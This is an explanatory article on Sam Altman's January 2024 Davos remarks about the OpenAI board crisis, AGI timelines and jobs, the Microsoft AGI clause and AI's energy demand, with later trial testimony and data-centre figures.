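# Sam Altman at Davos in January 2024: AGI, energy, regulation and the OpenAI board crisis

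## The OpenAI board crisis and what Altman said about it in Davos

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between 16 and 18 January 2024 he held four public conversations in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum brings together politicians and business leaders each January. He talked about how soon AI might match human abilities, how much energy it would need and who should set the rules for it. His interviewers also wanted to hear about the previous November, when OpenAI's board fired him and then reinstated him within five days. That dispute is relevant to the rest of what he said in Davos because it was about who controls OpenAI and whether its directors could rely on what he told them.

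### OpenAI and the firing of November 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Pursuing this mission took far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI restructured to let a for-profit subsidiary take investors' money. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion and reportedly owned 49% of the business, according to The Economist (2024).

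The nonprofit's board nevertheless governed the whole organisation, including the subsidiary, and could dismiss the chief executive. Most directors were independent and held no shares, so they had no financial reason to put growth ahead of the mission. VentureBeat reported from Davos that the board could also declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would end Microsoft's rights to the technology.

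In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In the statement OpenAI (2023) published that day, they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

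The firing met opposition almost at once. Brockman quit in protest, and Murati herself moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft offered Altman a job and promised to match the pay of anyone who followed him. More than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed, saying publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

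On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor promised a larger board, better governance and an independent review of what had happened.

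### Four conversations in three days

Altman arrived in Davos eight weeks later, with the review still under way.

| Date | Setting | Interviewer | Also speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Bloomberg House | Brad Stone | Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs |
| 17 January | Axios House | Ina Fried | None |
| 17 January | Conversation with *The Economist* | Zanny Minton Beddoes | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft |
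| 18 January | Forum panel, "Technology in a Turbulent World" | Fareed Zakaria | The heads of Salesforce, Accenture and Pfizer, and the British chancellor Jeremy Hunt |

Of the four, the Davos panel has a full published transcript. The World Economic Forum produced it with speech recognition software and warns that it may contain errors, but the wording of the main passages on the board matches the Associated Press report *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’* (Chan and Keaten, 2024). Bloomberg released its conversation as a recording, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*. Axios and *The Economist* quoted Altman's remarks in articles, often without the surrounding sentences, so the panel is the best guide to what he thought the crisis meant.

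### Altman's account of the crisis

Zakaria left the board crisis until the end of the panel. With less than a minute remaining, he asked what Altman had learned from it, "other than trust Satya Nadella". Altman's answer ran well over the minute and contained several claims, some of which could be true even if others were false.

Altman began by saying that OpenAI had known its board "had gotten too small" and lacked the experience it needed, but that the year had been so wild that "we sort of just neglected it". Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024) reports that he had given Fried the same lesson as management advice a day earlier: "Don't let important but not urgent problems fester."

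This is partly right. On a board of six, four people were enough to remove both the chief executive and the chairman, and none of the four had run a company on the scale that OpenAI was reaching. But Altman was one of the six, so he was partly responsible for the neglect. The board's size can help explain how the decision got through, and inexperience can help explain why the directors handled it badly, but neither explains why the four wanted him gone.

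Altman said that the stakes, stress and tension will all rise as the world gets closer to AGI, and that the board crisis was "a microcosm" of this for OpenAI. He thought it was probably not the most stressful thing the company would ever face. With every step towards very powerful AI, he said, "everybody's character gets like, plus 10 crazy points". His reasoning was that higher stakes put people under strain, which leads them to do strange things. He concluded that companies should prepare for odd failures and build up resilience before they need it.

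This is plausible as a forecast, though one episode can't do much to confirm it. But it is hard to square with Altman's earlier account of November 2023. In Axios' *Altman*, an interview from shortly after his formal return, he and Murati both stressed that neither safety concerns nor a research breakthrough had set off the fight. If that is right, the approach of AGI was at most a background pressure. By referring to "everybody's character", Altman also spreads the responsibility widely. The directors had complained about his conduct in particular, and he presents their complaint as another symptom of a strain that affects everyone.

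Finally, Altman said that the board had asked him, the day after firing him, whether he would discuss coming back, and that he had said no because he was "very pissed". He changed his mind because he did not want to see the value destroyed or to let down the staff and customers. He also said that "the company would be fine without me", since he had watched the executive team run it during those days. In November he had likewise told staff that the leadership team was clearly ready to manage without him.

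The two parts of that answer are in tension, because if OpenAI would have been fine without Altman, he did not need to return to save its value. They could both be true, though. The executives could probably have done the daily work, but the company was under threat because nearly all its employees said they would leave over the way he was removed. OpenAI might well have been fine if he had left on good terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who followed the affair closely in the newsletter thezvi, argued that Altman could at this point have helped with a handover and moved on, as most dismissed chief executives do, but chose to fight at the risk of breaking the company.

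Altman had been briefer and more guarded at Bloomberg House. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) reports that the firing left him "super confused", though he added, "but this is the structure". He had told people in the spring of 2023 that the board could fire him. "The board did have all of the power there," he said. Makanju, sitting beside him, attributed his return to pressure from employees. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last once the staff could leave together for Microsoft.

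He also told Stone that OpenAI would fill its board before looking at its legal structure, and that any group overseeing him needed "some accountability too". When the questions continued, he asked whether people really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera" rather than on what AGI was going to do.

Altman joked to Axios that in 2023 he "learned something about board members". He also admitted that he was not sure of Sutskever's exact employment status, though Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist. Minton Beddoes asked whether a future board might spring another surprise by declaring that AGI had arrived. Altman replied that he believed in learning lessons early, "when the stakes are relatively low". This fits his view of the board crisis as a microcosm of bigger crises to come.

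Nadella had the most money at stake, but he seemed the least troubled. At a separate Bloomberg event on 16 January he said, "I'm comfortable. I have no issues with any structure," as Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO says he's comfortable with OpenAI's non-profit board* reported. He had reason to be relaxed, because Microsoft had just shown that it could offer jobs to OpenAI's whole workforce within days. That ability protected Microsoft better than a vote on OpenAI's board would have.

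### The complaint about candour

Altman did not address the board's stated reason for firing him in any of his quoted answers in Davos. He had a fair reason to say little, since lawyers were still interviewing witnesses. He had also said in November that he hoped to learn from the review why he was ousted: "I'd like to understand it better."

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, and Taylor and Summers oversaw it as a committee of the new board. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The report itself stayed private (OODA Loop, 2024).

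Much of the summary favoured Altman. WilmerHale found that the old board had rushed, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The directors had not foreseen that firing him would destabilise the company, which supports what he said in Davos about inexperience. WilmerHale also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". On other points it sided with the directors. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that its statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the complaint about candour was the directors' real reason. It also found that the decision did not arise from worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, which weakens the idea that the crisis was a microcosm of tension around AGI.

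The published summary does not explain why trust broke down between Altman and the board. Its phrase "breakdown in trust" could describe a chief executive who deceived his directors or one whom his directors misread. Mowshowitz doubted that the investigation was serious, citing a *Washington Post* report in which a person whom the firm had interviewed said it offered no way to share information confidentially. The committee's independence is also open to question, because both its members joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. None of this shows that the findings are wrong, and several of them were uncomfortable for Altman, but outsiders could not check them against the evidence.

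Altman apologised at the time for how he had dealt with one former director, saying he could have shown "more grace and care". Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN* (2024) quotes a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

The details of the firing came out in court two years later. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and Musk's lawyers used the 2023 firing to attack Altman's credibility. Four of the people closest to the firing testified.

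Toner said there had been no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Toner said the starting point was an approach from Sutskever.

Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before the firing. He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

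Murati complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that this was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Even so, she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her fear is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company would have been fine without him.

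McCauley had thought the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," and she spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, also reported her saying that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Altman had started from the same thought in Davos, but he concluded that everyone would behave more strangely as AGI came closer, while McCauley concluded that the board needed a chief executive it could believe.

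These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the affair, and Murati has since co-founded an AI company. But Murati and Sutskever had both backed Altman's return, so their evidence can't be explained by a wish that the firing had succeeded. Four people in different positions also described much the same habit, which is stronger evidence than any one account.

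Under oath on 12 May, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly pressed him to concede that the directors had fired him for lying. He refused and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to Ruwitch (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal".

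He also described his return more vividly than he had in Davos. The Piedmont Exedra reported that he compared it to going back into a "burning building", and that he had set conditions, which he had not mentioned on the panel. One was that the old board be replaced by a stable new one that "would work with me". The directors did more than reverse a mistake, because three of them also gave up their seats and, with them, the power to hold him to account.

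So by 2026 the two sides agreed that trust had failed but disagreed about why, and the jury did not settle that disagreement. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, so the court did not need to decide whether Musk's accusations were true. He had alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which depend on what OpenAI's founders promised about the nonprofit and who profited from its change of course. Even a ruling on the merits would have addressed Altman's honesty with his directors in 2023 only indirectly, because it came in as evidence of his character.

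### The board and the company since then

OpenAI followed the order Altman had announced at Bloomberg House. In March 2024 the board grew to seven. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, joined along with Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, and Altman took back his seat. The directors also tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The appointments addressed Altman's complaint about the board's size and experience, if experience means running large organisations. Mowshowitz objected that the three new members had, as far as he could tell, no technical understanding of AI, so nobody on the board could check what Altman told it about the technology.

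In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

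Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal is disputed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2025 conversion and in an earlier deal with Microsoft without properly assessing what it received in return. When Microsoft's lawyer asked whether OpenAI lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission, Schizer answered that it could have had more.

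Even after the conversion, Altman was chief executive of both the company and the foundation that supervises the company's chief executive, a dual role he held at the time of the trial. When Molo asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

The board's membership has kept changing. Summers left in November 2025. In July 2026, as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock market listing, two bankers joined: David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). That September, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and his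 appointment largely meets Mowshowitz's objection. He also joined the board's safety committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. When he joined, he wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

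## The claim that AGI is near but will change less than expected

At Bloomberg House, Altman said that AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future", according to CNBC Africa. He expected it to change the world "much less than we all think", and he said the same about jobs.

Either claim could be true without the other, and both are vague. "Reasonably close-ish" sets no date. "Much less than we all think" compares the change with expectations that differed widely in January 2024. Some technology leaders had warned of human extinction, while the International Monetary Fund thought AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide. A change could fall far short of extinction and still be enormous. Altman did give one usable baseline, his own earlier view. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview* reports that he expected less disruption than he had previously assumed.

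### Why he expected less change

Altman thought AGI would arrive gradually. In The Economist's *The Sam and Satya show* (2024), he called progress towards it "surprisingly continuous" and compared it to the iPhone, where no single new model was a big leap but the latest is extraordinarily better than the first. If AGI is the next model in a yearly series, people will have time to get used to it. That is a reason to expect no sudden shock, but the total change could still be large. Smartphones improved in small steps and still changed how billions of people communicate, shop and find their way. The Decoder reported that Altman also said in Davos that AI progress was exponential and that the world would change faster and faster.

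He drew a second lesson from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. He said people had "a two-week freak-out" and then started asking why it was so slow. GZERO Media's *Different views* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 "did not change the world". He predicted that AGI would cause another two-week freak-out, after which people would go on with their lives. The reaction to GPT-4 is good evidence that people quickly get used to a new tool. But on the Davos panel he described the models of the time as "sometimes right, sometimes creative and often totally wrong". The modest effects of such a model are weak evidence about the effects of a system that outperforms people at most work.

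Zakaria asked on the panel what would be left for people if AI could analyse better than they could and perhaps even show more empathy. Altman replied that "humans really care about what other humans think" and gave chess as an example. Commentators said chess was finished when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Altman thought the game had never been more popular and said almost nobody watches two AIs play each other. He added that readers want to know about the person who wrote a book they love.

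Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, found this unconvincing. Zakaria had asked about people's core competence, and Altman replied mostly with what people like. His reply has some merit, because a preference for people can protect a job even where a machine is more skilled. But chess is a favourable case, because the audience comes to see two people compete. Few customers care whether a person or a machine processed their insurance claim. A game's popularity is also a poor guide to employment, since very few chess players earn a living from the game.

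Altman expected everyone to work at "a little bit higher of a level of abstraction". He gave his own job as an example, saying that he is not a great AI researcher but works out what OpenAI should do and coordinates the people who do it. He expected other jobs to become more like this, and he did not expect work to run out: "There will be no lack of demand, people will just do more."

But deciding and coordinating are also economically valuable work, so AGI might do them better too. In October 2025 Altman said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, according to *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By July 2026 he had decided that people did not really want one, because they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions. As in the chess argument, the human keeps the job because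 other people want a human in it, whether or not AI could do it.

Altman gave a more cheerful example in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). He used to find it ridiculous when would-be entrepreneurs had an idea but no technical skill, like someone with a great idea for a song who just needs "that guy with the guitar" to make it. Now AI lets them try out their ideas themselves. This moves them to a higher level of abstraction, but it is less good for the people whose technical skills they used to need.

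Altman qualified his forecast on the panel two days later. He admitted that "it does feel different this time", because general-purpose thinking is so close to what people treasure about humanity. When Zakaria raised the fears of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, Altman said it was easy to imagine AI having "massive effects on the world" and going very wrong. He had also told Axios that AI would help "vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery", which would be "a big, big deal". AI could have massive effects and people could still overestimate them. But Altman also keeps a sign above his desk that reads "no one knows what happens next", and anyone who believes that can't be very confident that AGI will change less than expected.

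### If AGI outperforms people at most paid work

The second claim is hardest to defend under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which says AGI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". If a system does most paid work better than people and costs less than their wages, employers have good reason to use it for most paid work, and jobs would change a great deal. Altman can avoid this conclusion in three ways, but each has a drawback.

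Altman could mean something weaker by AGI than a system that can replace most workers. "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means," he said in the conversation with *The Economist*, and he described a new model that is a lot better than last year's, which sounds more like a very good assistant. If that is what he means, his claim that AGI is near is easier to believe. However, his forecast of modest change would then not cover the effects of the system that OpenAI exists to build, which would still lie ahead.

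He could also say that businesses will adopt AGI slowly. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells language models to businesses, told CNBC in Davos that the technology would arrive quite soon but that companies would take "decades" to integrate it. Scarce chips and electricity could slow adoption further, because employers would save AI for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people. On this argument, the change would still be large eventually, but it would come much later than expected. The delay may not be that long, because a system that outperforms people at most work would presumably also be good at the tasks adoption requires, such as rewriting old software and redesigning procedures.

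Finally, customers might prefer human work even when a machine does it better. This is the only one of the three that supports Altman's claim as he made it, with full AGI and little change to jobs. It is plausible for nurses, teachers and musicians, but it would have to hold across most of the economy, including offices where customers never meet the staff. It also fits poorly with the charter's definition of AGI. If patients prefer a human nurse to a more skilled machine, the machine arguably does not outperform the nurse at work patients value, and if most jobs were like that, the machine would not count as AGI.

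### A softer tone than in 2023

VentureBeat read Altman's Davos remarks as a change of tone from "Planning for AGI and Beyond", an essay he had published in February 2023. In the essay, he wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, meaning one whose aims differ from its makers', "could cause grievous harm to the world". He also wrote that AGI could help people by "turbocharging the global economy" and producing scientific knowledge "that changes the limits of possibility". VentureBeat found him "noticeably softened" and "far less prophetic" in Davos, and connected this with the business audience and the end of a board that had been "laser-focused" on the dangers of AGI. CNBC also thought his tone had changed, but dated the change to the growing attention from regulators in 2023.

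The claims do differ in scale, since it is hard to turbocharge the global economy while changing jobs much less than people think. But the essay had also recommended adjusting to AI "incrementally", so his gradualism was not new. VentureBeat's article also came out on 17 January, a day before he spoke of "massive effects" on the panel. His public statements fit two explanations. He may have changed his mind after seeing how little GPT-4 disrupted, as The Decoder's account suggests, or he may have emphasised the part of his view that would reassure customers.

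### The AGI clause

The power of OpenAI's nonprofit board to declare AGI mattered because of the AGI clause in the company's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft would have no rights to a system the board declared to be AGI.

On 17 January, Minton Beddoes suggested to Altman and Nadella that if the board declared AGI, "all of the relationships you've got right now are kind of out the window". Altman replied that the board could sit down and there would be "a moment to reconsider". He said OpenAI hoped to go on commercialising its technology, but that it mattered here that "no one knows what happens next". Nadella said governments would also have a say.

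Her version somewhat overstated the effect on Microsoft, which would have kept its rights to earlier models under the terms VentureBeat quoted. Altman's version understated it, because those terms excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences once the board decided that it had been achieved, which is more than an opportunity to reconsider. His answer also fits badly with the iPhone comparison. If progress is continuous, there is no obvious point at which a model becomes AGI, yet the board would have had to choose one. Billions of dollars would have depended on that choice, although by Altman's own account nobody agreed on what the term meant.

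The clause ended in stages. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. By September 2026, AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. Brockman said so when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that AGI had arrived, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI could use the term more freely once a declaration no longer put any money at risk.

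### Whether AGI was near

Altman's later statements about OpenAI's progress toward AGI are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In February 2026 he said that OpenAI had "basically" built it, then explained that he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that in July he said AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was near the threshold. If the definition of AGI stayed the same, OpenAI could not have built it in February and still have been approaching it in July.

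On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Astra was much more capable than anything available in January 2024. According to TechSpot, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model had helped solve long-open mathematical problems. By late October, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman was discussing OpenAI's internal experiments on problems like Navier-Stokes, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra could also operate a computer.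 On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it took about 40 minutes to finish what took Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, 75 minutes.

If AGI means matching very able people at intellectual work, Altman was right that it was near, because it took less than three years. The charter's definition is more demanding, since it requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which includes building houses, cooking meals and lifting patients. A model that can solve open problems in mathematics but can't do such physical work does not clearly meet that definition. In July 2026 Altman himself thought that robots were still two to three years from a popular breakthrough like ChatGPT.

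### How much has changed

So far, employment figures mostly support Altman's second claim. The broadest evidence comes from the University of Maryland and LinkUp, a company that collects job listings. According to 新智元, they studied 155 million US job advertisements published since 2018 and found no sign that AI had depressed hiring across the economy by the end of 2025. The share of advertisements open to new graduates rose from 11.7% in late 2022 to 12.6% three years later.

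腾讯科技's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI had eliminated a net total of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, with young and entry-level workers hit hardest. That is about 190,000 jobs a year, or a little over 0.1% of a US workforce of roughly 160 million. The overall effect is small, but it could be serious for people looking for their first job.

The same article describes a study of nearly 22,000 US companies by Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data. Headcount grew by 10.2% among the companies that spent most on AI. AI might make companies want more workers, but growing companies also have more money to spend on AI, so it isn't clear from this figure which caused which.

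Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that the effect is mild because a job consists of many tasks, and AI can take over some of them without removing the job. Software engineers now leave much of the coding to AI, but he says their numbers are up by about 10% in a year because there was so much unwritten software to get through. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so Huang has an interest in this view. His argument also holds only while there is a backlog, because if demand stops growing, employers can use the same productivity gain to cut staff.

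These figures also mostly predate Astra. They show what happened while businesses used weaker models, so they are a limited test of a forecast about AGI.

In May 2026, Altman told a banking conference that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had also let an AI answer some of his messages, but went back to answering some himself because "we really do care about people", much as he had said about chess.

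In August he went further in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said he had expected disruption to follow quickly after GPT-4, but "the economy just has so much inertia", and people keep buying from the same companies. "I think it means we've all been too ambitious on timelines," he added, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reported. Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him calling the inertia "probably a good feature of human society".

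This fits part of what he said in Davos. By January 2024 he had already noticed that GPT-4 had not changed the world, and he had lowered his expectations. But if he really believed then that AGI would change jobs much less than people thought, it is odd that he was surprised two years later by the lack of entry-level job losses. He seems to have wavered in between. Asked about jobs in July 2025, he said, "No one knows what happens next" (Fortune, 2025). Around that time, 腾讯科技 reports, he was also warning that many jobs would disappear completely.

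Altman's reasons also differed. In Davos he relied mainly on lasting features of people, such as their interest in one another. In August he relied on inertia, which only delays change. His example was Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which kept its customers for a while after Netflix started mailing DVDs but went bankrupt in 2010. The August remarks therefore support a forecast of slow change better than one of small change.

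He also changed his iPhone comparison. In Davos he had used the iPhone as an example of steady progress without a big leap. In August he compared AI to the smartphones that came before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had found the right product. He said AI had not yet had its "iPhone moment" and blamed this mostly on "a product failure". If he is right, AI's effects could grow suddenly even while the models improve gradually.

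## The claim that AI needs an energy breakthrough

At Bloomberg House, Altman said that future AI would consume vastly more power than people expected. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said, as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters. He said the breakthrough could be fusion, which produces energy by joining light atomic nuclei, or radically cheaper solar power with storage, or something else at massive scale. He also wished the world would embrace nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms used in today's nuclear plants.

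He thought this pressure would help the climate. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don't Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI's demand "will force us to invest more" in ways of meeting it, and that none of these involve burning carbon. Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, a newsletter summary that slightly paraphrases him, also reports his prediction that computing power and energy will be the two important currencies of the future. The two are connected because data centres run on electricity, so on this view whoever has cheap energy can also have cheap intelligence.

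### Two readings of the claim

Altman's argument has two premises: AI will need far more electricity than people forecast, and existing sources can't supply it. If both are true, AI needs a new source of energy or a much cheaper version of an old one.

"No way to get there" could mean that AI can't grow to the size Altman had in mind without an energy breakthrough, whatever fuel it uses, or only that it can't grow cleanly without one, in which case companies could still expand by burning more gas. Altman seems to have meant the stronger claim, since he left fossil fuels off his list of technologies that could meet the demand, but the weaker claim is easier to defend.

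Both depend on how much electricity AI will need, and according to the Bloomberg headline, Altman said we still don't know. If nobody knows, it is hard to be certain existing sources will fall short. He also didn't say what "there" was or when AI would reach it. Popular Science's *Sam Altman* objected at the time that OpenAI kept its training methods secret, so outsiders could only guess how much computing its future models would need.

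### How much electricity data centres use

The best public figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% from 2024. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

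A year earlier the IEA had forecast that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). The forecast barely changed during a year of booming investment, which counts against Altman's premise that demand will far exceed expectations. But the IEA made the earlier forecast more than a year after he spoke, so it doesn't show what people expected in January 2024. The agency also thinks demand could turn out higher after 2030, once manufacturers relieve the shortages of chips and electrical equipment that now limit data centres.

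Better chips and software might curb energy demand. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

Total energy use keeps rising despite efficiency gains because people do more computing as it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal use. Generating a video or running an AI agent, which carries out a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their power use by 2030 despite record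 gains in efficiency.

If the energy per task fell to a tenth in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did roughly 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. So efficiency gains have not reduced electricity demand, though without them demand would presumably have grown much faster or run into shortages sooner. The rebound will last only as long as people keep finding more AI work worth paying for.

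### What has powered AI since 2024

In principle, existing energy sources could cover the growth that the IEA expects in data centres' electricity demand. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that global solar output will rise by more than 600 TWh every year to 2030. Data centres will need about 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, so one year's additional solar output would exceed five years' growth in their demand. However, other users also want that electricity, and a data centre needs power at its own site, including at night.

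The main difficulty has been getting enough power to particular sites quickly. Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. Grid connections are slow, so many American developers plan to build gas plants beside their data centres.

OpenAI has done this in Texas. Through the Stargate project, OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. The first site, in Abilene, runs on a mix of on-site gas and grid power that includes local wind, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the gas plant's capacity as 360.5 megawatts (MW). That is about 30% of the 1.2 gigawatts (GW) planned for the site,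 a figure from Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects. Gas could supply more or less than 30% of Abilene's electricity, because the Texas grid also burns gas and the turbines need not run all the time.

Gas equipment is also scarce. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports waits of up to seven years for the large turbines that power stations normally use. Crusoe, OpenAI's development partner in Abilene, bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines instead. Elsewhere in west Texas, a developer reserved turbines years before it had any customers, which helped it win a deal with Chevron and Microsoft, according to Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026).

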